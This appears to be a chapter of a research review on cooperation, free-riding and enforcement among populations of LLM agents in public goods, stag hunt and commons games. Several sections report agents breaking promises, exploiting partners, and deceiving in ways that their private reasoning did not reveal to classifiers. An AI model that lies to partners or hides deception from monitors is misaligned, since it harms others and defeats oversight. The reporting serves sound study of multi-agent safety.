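These results make it risky to test four agents and assume four hundred will behave the same way. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies the effect of size in a simpler setting. In its naming game, two agents at a time each choose one of two words, and both score points if the words match. Neither can gain by defecting, so the game involves coordination but not free-riding.

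The researchers measured how likely each of four models was to choose each word after every possible recent history. They then used these probabilities to simulate populations of two to about ten thousand agents.

With one pair of words, GPT-4o populations settled on one particular word in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and 100% with 1,000. With another pair, a single Llama 3.1 agent tended to prefer one word, but populations of six or more tended to settle on the other. The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

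A few chance matches at the start can decide the outcome in a small population, but in a large one chance evens out and the model's own tendencies determine the result. If social dilemmas work similarly, small tests might produce a mix of good and bad outcomes where a large deployment would reliably produce only one or the other. Flint and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure the effect of size on cooperation rather than assume it is negligible.

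People may also adapt to large groups better than language models do. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026), both did worse at a group guessing game as the group grew, but the effect was often stronger for the models. Some people, but no language-model agents, kept the same guess for a whole game. More people did this in larger groups, which left fewer players who needed to coordinate.

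### How self-interest spreads while totals fall

So far, the selfish share has been fixed, but it can change if users copy agents that earn more. A defector earns more than its partners in any mixed group, so comparisons within a group would favor defection. Users might also compare agents across groups, so defection will not necessarily spread.

Suppose eight agents play the four-agent public goods game in two separate groups:

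| Group | Each cooperator earns | Each defector earns |
|---|---|---|
| Four cooperators | 20 | – |
| One cooperator, three defectors | 5 | 15 |
| Average across both groups | 17 | 15 |

Inside the mixed group, defectors earn 10 points more than the cooperator. Across both groups, though, cooperators earn 2 points more on average, because four of the five are in a group without defectors. Users would therefore copy the cooperators if they compared the averages across both groups, but the defectors if they looked only at the mixed group.

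This advantage depends on keeping the cooperators together. A random split of the same eight agents puts four cooperators in one group only one time in seven. Otherwise, one group has three cooperators and the other has two, and cooperators average 13 points while defectors average 21.7. Over all possible splits, cooperators average 13.6 points and defectors 20.7.

Repeated play helps cooperators because they can stop contributing when somebody defects. Suppose the game lasts 20 rounds and each cooperator stops for good after the first defection. In the first round, a player earns 5 points less by cooperating than by defecting. But if all three partners also cooperate, the player earns 190 points more over the other 19 rounds. In a large population divided at random into groups of four, cooperators earn more on average than defectors if they make up more than about 30% of the population.

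In groups of 64, a cooperator gets the extra 190 points only if all 63 partners cooperate, so cooperators earn more only if they make up more than about 95% of the population. If 80% of agents cooperate, the chance that three random partners are all cooperators is about one in two, but for 63 partners it is less than one in a million. Large random groups also tend to have similar mixtures, so there are few unusually cooperative groups for users to copy.

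More tolerant cooperators would keep contributing in large groups, but defectors would then keep their advantage. In the earlier example with 48 collective and 16 selfish GPT strategies, all agents earn nearly the maximum, but the selfish ones earn slightly more by skipping three rounds. If users copied the selfish agents because they earn more, the selfish share would eventually pass one half and contributions would stop.

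Cooperators may also do better if agents meet their neighbours rather than random strangers. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 GPT-4o agents played a repeated two-player dilemma on different networks while their prompts evolved over 100 generations. Cooperation persisted on every network, but its stability depended heavily on the network's structure.

### When users copy what pays

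Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users, each with one of the three models and either a collective or a selfish instruction. In each generation, the simulation put their agents into random groups of either 4 or 64 until every agent had played at least four games. Each user then compared payoffs with another random user and might copy that user's model and instruction. Users could see each other's model and instruction but not the exact strategy, so anyone who switched got a new strategy from the matching set. A few users also changed their model or instruction at random.

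The pressure to copy successful users was mild. Willis and colleagues rescaled payoffs to run from 0 to 1. A user had a 50% chance of copying an equally successful peer and a 52.5% chance of copying one who earned 0.1 more. The simulation ran for 2,000 generations, so even small differences could add up. The table shows averages over the last 100 generations of 100 runs.

| Game | Group size | Collective users | Welfare efficiency |
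|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | 4 | 40% | 65% |
| Public goods game | 64 | 11% | 4% |
| Threshold game | 4 | 18% | 57% |
| Threshold game | 64 | 9% | 23% |
| Shared stock | 4 | 56% | 91% |
| Shared stock | 64 | 19% | 15% |

In groups of 64, selfish users dominated all three games. The groups scored 4% in the public goods game and 23% in the threshold game, where they would have scored 24% if nobody had ever contributed. Selfish GPT strategies were especially successful, with 65% of users in the public goods game and 80% in the threshold game.

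Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in groups of four to group selection, in which successful cooperative groups offset cooperators' losses in mixed groups. This could happen because a few cooperators get cooperative partners by chance and attract imitators, or because collective strategies earn more on average, as in the 20-round example.

The second explanation fits the results better. Playing more games per generation should make luck less important, but increasing the number from 4 to 16 hardly changed the results. In the public goods game with groups of four, efficiency fell from 65% to 63%.

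The 91% efficiency for the shared stock also depends heavily on the choice of model. About 84% of users ended up with Gemini, split almost evenly between the two instructions. When Willis and colleagues made users four times as sensitive to payoff differences, 87% of users ended up with selfish Gemini strategies, and efficiency rose to 94%. These strategies preserved the stock in small groups despite their selfish instruction, so their spread didn't lower the collective payoff.

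Sensitivity to payoffs mattered more than the number of games. In the public goods game with groups of 64, efficiency was 19% when users were a quarter as sensitive and 1% when they were four times as sensitive. Larger groups did worse than smaller ones in every version. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) points out that, under this kind of copying, raising the stakes works like raising sensitivity. In its simulated populations, higher stakes helped unconditional defectors take over.

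The simulation's agents are anonymous, have two actions and follow fixed strategies. Its users care only about payoffs and have no brand loyalty or switching costs, either of which could slow the spread of selfish agents. Willis and colleagues therefore treat the results as a sign of risk, not a prediction of what a particular deployment would do.

### Large groups and large populations

A newer experiment seems to show the opposite, with better outcomes in a larger population. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) had five models play a game in groups of six. Each player starts with 40 units and contributes 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total falls short of 120, a catastrophe may wipe out everyone's savings. In the games used to study imitation, the researchers didn't tell any agents to be selfish.

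Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost always contributed its exact fair share of 20 units, and all-Gemini groups always reached the target. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units a round but nothing in the last round. Only 11 of 30 groups with one Qwen agent and five Gemini agents reached the target.

If Qwen withholds only those last 2 units and the others contribute their fair share, the group just misses the target. With a 90% chance of catastrophe, each Gemini agent can then expect to keep 2 units instead of 20, while Qwen can expect to keep 2.2. Qwen loses almost as much as each of the others, but it can still expect to earn more than they do. Huynh and colleagues proved that, unless catastrophe is certain, a member who contributes less than another in the same group can always expect to earn more, because both face the same risk and the one who contributes less has more left to lose or keep.

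The researchers used payoffs from their experiments to simulate agents that copy more successful ones. When the population was a single group of six, so that agents could compare themselves only with members of their own group, Qwen became the most common model. At a 90% risk, groups then reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if every model had been equally common.

When 30 agents played in random groups of six, the payoffs of agents in successful groups also counted, and Gemini became the most common model at moderate or high risk. This switch happened with as few as seven or eight agents. At low risk, Qwen was the most common in both populations. These outcomes changed when the researchers weakened the pressure to copy or removed one of the leading models.

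Huynh and colleagues enlarged the population while keeping groups at six, whereas Willis and colleagues enlarged the groups while keeping the population at 512. A larger population lets users see successful groups elsewhere, but larger groups make it less likely that any successful groups exist.

### Earlier experiments and selection by accident

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reports an early experiment on how cooperation changes across generations of agents. Twelve agents played a game in which a donor gives up some of its resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. Donors could see how generous the recipient had been to its previous partner. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

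Over ten generations, donations rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, changed little among Gemini 1.5 Flash agents and fell among GPT-4o agents. But cooperation among Claude agents rose sharply in only three of five runs. In those three, the first generation had donated an average of 50% to 54% of its resources, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society may need a certain level of initial generosity, though five runs are too few to establish that level.

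Cooperators had an advantage here that they lack in a public goods game, because a donor can give less to a stingy partner without hurting anybody else.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, also studied a two-player game, the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They asked models to write complete strategies for it and simulated competition among aggressive, cooperative and neutral agents. Their later work applied the same approach to large groups.

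Vallinder and Hughes couldn't tell how much of the rise in generosity came from selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, so the model may have made the strategies more generous each time it rewrote them.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, dealt with this problem by adding a comparison without selection. They gave arithmetic problems to 20 agents, which all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but had different system prompts. When an agent went bankrupt, a new agent with a rewritten copy of a successful agent's prompt replaced it. In the comparison, the researchers chose at random which agents to replace and which to copy.

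In one market, agents had to pay for each token (a word or part of a word) they produced but lost nothing for wrong answers. Their accuracy fell from 37% to 10% over 25 rounds. In another market, which fined wrong answers, accuracy rose to 94%. Without selection, accuracy went from 38% to 67%, a change that wasn't statistically significant. By the end, accuracy in both markets differed significantly from accuracy without selection.

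The agents didn't know how the market paid, received no feedback and didn't remember earlier rounds. The arithmetic market wasn't a social dilemma, but self-interest could spread in the same way. If users chose the fastest assistants, and those also used a shared service most aggressively, free-riding would spread even though nobody had asked for it.

### When selfish learners reach cooperation

Agents can also change their strategies by learning from their own payoffs instead of copying others. *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* (McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin, 2021) simulated learners that played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and adjusted their strategies to raise only their own payoffs. When 1,000 learners stayed in fixed pairs, average payoffs ended close to 1 point a round, the payoff from mutual defection. When they kept changing partners, average payoffs eventually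 reached 3 points, the payoff from mutual cooperation.

Each meeting between the simulated learners lasted about 10,000 rounds, so partners had plenty of time to reward or punish each other before they separated. This may explain why the result differs from Tewolde and colleagues' finding that changing partners made language models less cooperative.

In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) found that differences in learning speed can also lead selfish learners to cooperate. Each of their 2,500 agents had one probability of cooperating after its partner cooperated and another after its partner defected. At each step, the agents played against the whole population and adjusted both probabilities in whichever direction raised their own payoff fastest.

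When all agents learned at the same speed, they ended up always defecting. When their speeds varied around the same average, they learned to return cooperation almost every time and to forgive about half of all defections. This strategy, called generous tit-for-tat, earned them almost as much as unconditional cooperation would have.

The explanation lies in how agents respond to each other. If cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by c and raises its partner's by b, cooperating more benefits the agent only if it raises the partner's probability of cooperating by at least c/b. This threshold was one half in the main simulation. The agents started with random strategies, and most responded too weakly to make cooperation worthwhile, so they all became less forgiving. Fast learners soon stopped cooperating, but some slow learners would still return cooperation, which made it worthwhile for the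 others to cooperate again.

To check this, Wolfe and Plotkin gave all agents the same low learning speed once forgiveness had disappeared. The population still reached cooperation, because there were still enough agents that would return it. When they instead started with equal speeds and introduced differences once forgiveness had disappeared, the population ended up defecting.

These simulations show that selfish learning doesn't always lead to defection, but they didn't involve language models or large groups playing a single game. Each agent responded to one partner at a time, so it could single out defectors. Population size still mattered. With ten learners, the same settings could lead to either outcome, while with 1,000 they nearly always led to the same one.

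## Whether communication restrains or helps a free-rider

Agents that can talk may agree on who contributes, warn each other about a free-rider or forgive a mistake. But a free-rider may promise to contribute and then keep its money. Economists call such messages cheap talk, which *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) defines as communication that is costless, non-binding and unverifiable.

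### When a free promise is believable

Farrell and Rabin argue in *Cheap Talk* (1996) that the effect of talk depends a lot on what the speaker gains from being believed. They reject the common beliefs that talk generally leads to efficient outcomes and that nobody should ever believe it because speaking requires no sacrifice.

In the four-player stag hunt described earlier, a hare hunter gets 3 points whatever the others do. An agent that plans to hunt a hare therefore gains nothing by saying "stag", so the others have little reason to doubt an agent that says it. In a public goods game, an agent gains when the others contribute, whether or not it contributes itself. Contributors and free-riders have the same reason to promise a contribution, so the others can't tell from the promise alone who will keep it.

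*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) tests groups of four different models in both kinds of game. In the stag hunt, letting each agent broadcast one word before choosing raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7%.

In a ten-round public goods game with a factor of 1.6, messages between agents raised contributions from 48% of the endowment to 71%, but average earnings fell from 184.4 tokens to 127.5. Agents could pay to reduce each other's earnings after every round, and those that signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. By the payoff formula, the average agent would have earned about 258 tokens without messages and 285 with them if no one had been punished, so punishment reduced average earnings by about 73 tokens without messages and 158 with them.

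When Madmoun and Lahlou raised the factor to 4, messages brought contributions to 100%. But in a group of four, a factor of 4 returns every contributed token in full to its owner, so agents gain nothing by free-riding and the conflict of interest disappears.

Even in a stag hunt, one liar can greatly reduce the group's payoffs. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, one of four agents always said "stag" and then hunted a hare. Its partners' average earnings fell from 8.0 points a round to 1.5. Nearly all of them hunted the stag in the first round, and between 27% and 43% still did in each later round, although the hunt could never succeed. The group earned about 7.5 points a round, less than if all four had hunted hares. The liar itself earned only 3 points a round, so a saboteur would behave this way, but a self-interested agent would have no reason to.

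### Honest and deceptive agents in pairs

Tirapongprasert and colleagues tested the effect of communication when some agents have a reason to lie. All their agents ran on Gemma-3-12B, a small Google model, with the neutral, benevolent or deceptive persona described earlier. The benevolent prompt also instructed the agent to value its opponent's payoff as much as its own, but to defend itself against exploitation.

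Each game lasted 30 rounds, but the agents didn't know how long it would last. The simulation had a 10% chance of reversing each choice, so a partner couldn't be sure whether a defection was deliberate. In half the games, each agent also sent one sentence per round, which the others read before their next choice. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the researchers ran every pairing 15 times with messages and 15 times without.

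Messages helped honest agents recover from defections. In one silent game between neutral agents, one defected in round 6 to test the other. Each then retaliated just as the other returned to cooperation, and by round 20 they had settled into mutual defection. In a game with messages, two neutral agents both defected in rounds 16 and 17, but one wrote that it hoped to cooperate from then on, and both cooperated in round 18. Across all games, messages raised a neutral agent's chance of returning to cooperation after mutual defection from 9% to 22%.

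This worked because honest agents' messages were informative. Benevolent agents never broke a promise to cooperate, and neutral agents broke about 1% of theirs. Deceptive agents broke 84%, so a partner could learn almost nothing about their next move from their messages.

Reading a deceptive agent's private reasoning wouldn't have exposed the deception. Classifiers trained on that text did no better than chance at telling planned lies from promises broken only by the random flips. A classifier trained on the model's internal activations separated the two perfectly. However, the researchers recorded those activations as the model declared its action, so the classifier may have detected the choice to defect rather than an intention to deceive.

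The table gives the average payoff per round for each pairing. The paper doesn't label these figures as coming from games with messages, but they fit its results for those games.

| Agent | Against neutral | Against deceptive | Against benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| Deceptive | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| Benevolent | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

A deceptive agent earned less than either of the other types would have with the same partner, whatever that partner's type. Tirapongprasert and colleagues simulated a population in which a type spreads when it earns more than average, and repeated the simulation with 2,000 resampled sets of results. With messages, deceptive agents died out, and a fully benevolent population was stable in 70% of cases. Without messages, a fully deceptive population was stable in 26%.

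Selection for higher earnings worked against lying, but it also led away from the most productive population. Benevolent agents earn only 0.01 points more than neutral ones when facing a neutral partner, yet a fully benevolent population earns clearly less per agent than a fully neutral one.

Messages can also help pairs simply by steadying erratic play. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), four small models played four two-player games, and messages cut the rate at which agents changed their action between rounds from 63.8% to 18.9%. Mutual cooperation and payoffs also rose. Part of the benefit came from steadier play, since two of the models had switched actions in more than 90% of rounds without messages, even in a game where cooperating is always the better choice.

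### A liar in the cleaning game

Tirapongprasert and colleagues also put four agents in an orchard where each either harvests or cleans every round. Harvesters split the round's apples equally, and cleaners get none. Waste grows by 8 units a round and each cleaner removes 4, so two cleaners keep it level. The crop starts to shrink once waste passes 15 units and disappears at 100.

In the next table, one member of each group has a different persona from the other three. The figures are average apples per round.

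| Group | Lone agent, with messages | Each partner, with messages | Total, with messages | Lone agent, silent | Each partner, silent | Total, silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 deceptive, 3 benevolent | 7.13 | 1.38 | 11.27 | 3.76 | 2.14 | 10.18 |
| 1 deceptive, 3 neutral | 7.87 | 1.21 | 11.50 | 3.92 | 2.03 | 10.01 |
| 1 neutral, 3 benevolent | 1.50 | 2.39 | 8.67 | 4.03 | 1.72 | 9.19 |
| 1 benevolent, 3 neutral | 2.17 | 2.07 | 8.38 | 2.03 | 2.45 | 9.38 |

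Communication helped a deceptive free-rider but restrained a neutral one. Among benevolent partners, messages nearly doubled the deceptive agent's harvest and cut each partner's by about a third. When a neutral agent took its place, messages reduced that agent's harvest from 4.03 to 1.50 and raised its partners' harvests. Both agents are self-interested, but neutral agents never harvested after promising to clean, whereas deceptive agents did so in 43% of the rounds in which they harvested.

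The false promises seem to have kept the partners working. The deceptive agent's partners cleaned in 62% to 63% of rounds without messages and in 71% to 78% with them.

In a two-player game, an agent can single out a lying partner, but in the orchard, an agent that responds to a lie by no longer cleaning lets waste build up for the whole group. Tirapongprasert and colleagues add that, because the messages went to everybody, no single partner was responsible for calling out the liar. The agents saw who had harvested in recent rounds, so they could have checked the promises against that record, though the random flips gave the liar an excuse.

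The partners also had a milder option than letting the orchard decay. Two cleaners are enough, so the three partners could have taken turns harvesting alongside the deceptive agent, one per round. If the group had still collected 11.27 apples, the deceptive agent would have received 5.64 and each partner 1.88 instead of 1.38. Exploitation was possible because the benefit of cleaning was shared, but the partners made it worse by cleaning more than necessary.

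### Why the group total rose

The deceptive agent harmed its partners but did not lower the collective payoff. With messages, the group of one deceptive and three benevolent agents earned a total of 11.27 apples a round, while the two mixed groups without a deceptive member earned 8.67 and 8.38. Replacing a neutral agent with a deceptive one alongside three benevolent agents raised the total by 2.60 apples, because the deceptive agent earned 5.63 more than the neutral one and the benevolent agents each earned about 1 less.

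Tirapongprasert and colleagues explain that the more cooperative groups cleaned too much and left apples unharvested. One harvester can collect the whole crop, so apples go to waste only when all four agents clean. If each agent independently cleaned in three quarters of rounds, all four would clean at once in about 32% of them. An agent that nearly always harvests prevents this waste, much as the few collectors did among the altruists in McKee and colleagues' cleaning task.

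A group can get this benefit without a deceptive member. Two agents could clean while two harvest, and then swap, which would keep the full crop growing and divide it equally. The agents could use messages to arrange this, but in both groups without a deceptive member, the total was lower with messages than without.

The table of totals also has no group made up entirely of benevolent agents for comparison, since both groups without a deceptive agent included self-interested neutral members.

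The deceptive agents were not pure free-riders either, since they must have cleaned fairly often. Groups with three of them still earned 10.75 or 11.25 apples a round when agents could send messages. If those three had cleaned only by accident, waste would have kept rising even with the fourth agent cleaning every round.

All these results come from one 12-billion-parameter model, which is far weaker than current frontier models. A stronger model might work out a rotation or lie more convincingly.

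### Promises among larger models

Larger models break promises even when nobody tells them to deceive. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned public promises to nine models in one-off games, and the models broke them in 56.6% of scenarios. When they broke a promise, most of the models usually didn't acknowledge it in their reasoning. In the public goods game, if the others keep their word, any lie that raises the liar's payoff lowers the group's.

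*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in repeated games, with groups of five agents playing for ten rounds. Each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action and then chose one. In groups of a single model, agents broke between 0% and 98.6% of their announcements, depending on the model and the game. Where lying was most common, agents had already described the lie in their private plan more than 90% of the time.

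One of the six games was the diner's dilemma, in which five diners split the bill equally. Each diner gets 3 points if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one. If just one orders the expensive dish, that diner gets 6.8 and the others get 1.8 each, so the total falls from 15 to 14.

Llama groups broke 98% of their announcements but still earned 2.99 points each, because they announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one. A broken promise is therefore not always a defection. When Claude joined four Llama agents, it earned 5.5 to 6.0 points a round and each Llama agent earned just under 2. These averages put the group's total at about 13.5 to 13.8, against 14.95 for five Llama agents. A lone defector would directly lower the total by 1 point, so most of the drop was direct loss, and the Llama agents cooperated only slightly less.

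Shi and colleagues think Llama treats announcements as commitments while GPT and Claude treat them as nonbinding. That may overstate how much the messages mattered. A lone Llama agent's order matched its GPT or Claude partners' announcements only 52% to 59% of the time, and in all-Llama groups, Llama ordered the cheap dish regardless of what anyone announced. The experiment had no groups without announcements, so it can't establish how much the announcements contributed to the exploitation.

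Honesty also didn't guarantee cooperation. When GPT and Claude played together, both at first announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round they truthfully announced the expensive dish. Their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, but their payoff stayed at 2 points throughout.

Communication worked better in Seyedin, Yun and colleagues' *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), where groups of five agents played a 20-round public goods game. When all five agents ran on the same model, public messages raised the average share of decisions in which agents contributed anything from 59% to 92%. Private messages alone raised it only to 70%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated less with private messages than with no messages. Qwen Plus never contributed in silent groups, reached only 62% when agents had both public and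 private messages, and broke a fifth of its promises.

Four Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents nevertheless kept a group with one Qwen agent at 99.5% cooperation for all 20 rounds, although they couldn't punish it. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that a group of five can restrain one defector but not two. The partners also seem to matter. In every group of five different models that included Qwen, cooperation was at least 9 percentage points lower without a manager who could punish, even in the group where Qwen was the only habitual defector. Each result rests on five games. All these mixed groups could talk, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the messages from that of cooperative partners.

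## Whether sanctions, contracts and mediators contain free-riders

A promise doesn't change payoffs, so an agent that gains by defecting still gains after promising not to. Punishment, contracts and similar remedies are meant to remove that gain. In the four-agent public goods game, where each agent has 10 points and the pot doubles, a lone defector earns 25 points instead of 20. A remedy deters a self-interested agent if it reduces the defector's payoff by more than those 5 points.

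### Removing the gain from defecting

Playing repeatedly with the same partners can be enough to deter free-riding. Suppose three agents contribute until somebody defects and then stop for good. The fourth earns 20 points a round by contributing, or 25 once and 10 a round afterwards by defecting. Contributing has the higher expected total if the chance of another round is always above one in three. But if the fourth agent defects anyway, the response that was meant to deter it leaves everybody with 10 points a round.

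Reputation extends the threat of withheld cooperation to agents that keep changing partners, as long as new partners can see how an agent behaved before. Those partners then contribute nothing when they meet a known defector. In a public goods game, they also lose what they could have earned from each other, so reputation works better where they can exclude the defector and keep cooperating among themselves.

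Punishment directly lowers the defector's payoff. A fine of 5 points leaves it with 20 points, the same as if it had contributed, and any larger fine leaves it worse off. An agent that withholds only part of its endowment gains half a point for each point withheld, so the fine has to exceed half the amount withheld to deter it. If the group catches only half of all defections, the fines have to be twice as large.

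The contract described earlier, which makes a defector give each partner 2 points, also removes the gain from defecting. So does the mediator that contributes only if all four agents delegate to it. The table shows a single round in which one agent defects despite the contract, or refuses to delegate to the mediator and keeps its points.

| Remedy | Defector earns | Partners earn | The group earns |
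|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 15 each | 70 |
| One partner spends 2 points on a fine of 6 | 19 | 13 for the punisher, 15 for the others | 62 |
| Contract with a payment of 6 | 19 | 17 each | 70 |
| Mediator that needs all four | 10 | 10 each | 40 |

In each of these cases, the defector would have done better by cooperating, but the group's losses vary a lot. The fine destroys 8 points, while the contract only moves points from the defector to its partners. With the mediator, the group loses everything it could still have gained.

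### Who pays for punishment

The fine in the table uses a ratio common in experiments, with 1 point spent for every 3 removed. Spending 1 point would leave the defector with 22, so somebody has to spend 2, and that member ends up with less than the contributors who leave enforcement to others. Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem, because members can free-ride on enforcement just as they can on the public good.

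*Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026) models the problem with three types of player. Defectors contribute nothing, cooperators contribute, and punishers contribute and also pay a cost γ to impose a larger fine β on each defector in their group. A cooperator therefore earns more than a punisher whenever their group contains a defector. If users copy whichever agent earns more, they will tend to replace punishers with cooperators, and defectors will then face fewer fines.

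In a small group, punishing can be in the punisher's own interest. If the fine persuades the defector to contribute again, the punisher gains 5 points in the next round, more than the 2 it spent. In a group of 100, a defector gains 9.8 points, so an adequate fine costs the punisher 4 points. The defector's return to cooperation earns the punisher only 0.2 points a round, so recovering the cost takes 20 rounds, and the other 98 members get the same benefit without paying.

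In a one-off game, the punisher never gets its money back, which may help explain why o1 punished norm-breakers less than GPT-4o did.

### Choosing a group with sanctions

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested whether language models would pay for enforcement. Seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose between a group with sanctions and a group without, then decided how much of its 20 tokens to contribute to its group's pot. The pot was multiplied by 1.6 and shared only among that group's members. In the group with sanctions, each member had another 20 tokens to spend on rewarding or punishing the others. Spending 1 token either gave another member 1 token or took away 3. The agents couldn't talk to each other, and their identifiers changed every round, so they couldn't build reputations.

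If all seven joined the group with sanctions, a lone defector would gain the 15.4 tokens calculated earlier. The other six could remove that gain by spending 1 token each, which would fine the defector 18 tokens. If just one of the six spent nothing, the fine would be 15 tokens, and the defector would still gain 0.4.

The table compares some of the models with people who played a similar game in a 2006 experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach. An agent earns 40 tokens a round if nobody contributes and 52 if everybody contributes everything.

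| Players | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Average payoff | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | – | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 46.8 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 48.1 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 41.4 | 0.50 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 37.0 | 0.88 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 39.8 | 0.60 |

Llama contributed about as much as people did, and o1-mini contributed less than a third as much. GPT-4o earned more than Llama while contributing 5 tokens less. By the payoff formula, Llama's contributions should have brought in about 51.2 tokens a round, 4.4 more than it earned. Rewards only move tokens from one member to another, so punishment must account for the difference. Each punishment costs the group 4 tokens in total, so slightly more than one per agent per round would explain the gap.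 GPT-4o punished almost nobody and kept nearly all its gain. The o3-mini agents, which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran only once at this setting, ended up with less than if they had neither contributed nor punished.

People punished more often than they rewarded, while all the models did the reverse. Rewards can deter free-riding if defectors miss out on them. In the four-agent game, if each member gives 2 points to every other contributor, a defector gives up 6 points to gain 5. But rewarding others also uses up points, and an agent can collect rewards without giving any.

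Each group ran on a single model, so the results don't show whether six Llama agents could discipline one o1-mini. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran the simulations in early 2025, and all the models are now old.

### When agents punish the wrong way

Newer evidence is less encouraging. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) had small open-weight models play a ten-round public goods game in groups of four, with and without the option to punish. This option usually raises contributions among people, but it lowered final-round contributions in four of the nine models for which he could compare the two conditions, by up to 53% of the endowment.

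The typical model spent 2.5 points per agent per round on punishment. At the usual rate of three points removed for each point spent, that takes away another 7.5 points, for a total loss of 10. Full cooperation in this game adds 12 points per agent, so punishment could use up most of the benefit even if it achieved full cooperation. Contributions fell furthest among the models that spent the most on punishment, and the two models that never punished didn't change their contributions at all.

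One reason may be that punishment had little to correct, because most of the models contributed more at the end of the game than at the start without it. Heavy punishment also removed the benefit that Madmoun and Lahlou's agents got from talking.

Sanctions also have to target the free-riders. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model directed its punishment at low contributors. Agents of every model size hardly retaliated. The punishment an agent received in one round was almost uncorrelated with the punishment it gave in the next. Human free-riders often retaliate against their punishers, so punishing an AI agent may be less likely to start a feud than punishing a person.

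Punishing only those who break a rule can protect a shared resource. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* simulated ten rule-based agents that could punish a member only for exceeding the group's harvest limit. When the researchers switched off punishment after 15 steps, cooperation declined and the resource ran down faster.

### Six models under four mechanisms

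Contracts and mediators remove much of the guesswork about whom to punish, because their terms specify what happens to a defector. Tewolde and colleagues' benchmark, CoopEval, compared contracts and mediators with repetition and reputation. They tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The prompts told every agent to maximise its own points.

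The agents played four games:

- **Prisoner's dilemma:** two players each choose whether to cooperate.
- **Public goods game:** three players share a pot that grows by half.
- **Traveler's dilemma:** two sellers each gain by slightly undercutting the other's price.
- **Trust game:** one player decides whether to invest more with another, who decides whether to share the returns.

The researchers tested every combination of models three times. In repeated games, the agents saw the previous three rounds and knew there was an 80% chance of another round. With the reputation mechanism, they changed partners each round but could see each new partner's record. One version of the record showed only the partner's own games, and a fuller version added the histories of its past opponents.

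For contracts and mediators, each agent proposed a design, and then all the agents voted on which to use. A contract took effect only if every agent signed it, while a mediator acted for however many agents delegated to it.

The table shows average payoffs as a share of the possible gain, from 0% if everybody defects to 100% if everybody cooperates. For the last column, the researchers simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common.

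| Rules | All four games | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game | All four games, after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 10% | 3% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 77% | 33% | 99% |
| Reputation, own record | 32% | 41% | 17% | – |
| Reputation, fuller record | 23% | 36% | 10% | – |
| Mediator | 70% | 83% | 47% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 84% | 88% | 100% |

The newer models nearly always defected in one-off games without special rules, with or without reasoning. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most games but free-rode about 80% of the time in the public goods game.

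Contracts worked best overall, and their advantage was largest in the public goods game. Moving from two players to three cut the gain from repetition and mediators roughly in half but left the gain from contracts about the same. This may be because a good contract doesn't require an agent to predict what others will do, while under repetition an agent has to trust two partners instead of one. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, no matter what the others chose.

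#### When partners changed

Cooperation fell sharply when agents met new partners every round, even though they could see the partners' records. In the first round of the public goods game under the reputation mechanism, every model except Gemini free-rode 50% to 100% of the time. Agents even cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record, so an agent had little reason to build a good reputation.

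Giving the models more information about past play didn't help either. An agent that defects to punish a defector looks uncooperative if others see only its own choices. A fuller record that includes its partner's earlier choices should show that the defection was a punishment, but the models cooperated less when they had this record. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models may handle long histories poorly.

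#### Who gained from the rules

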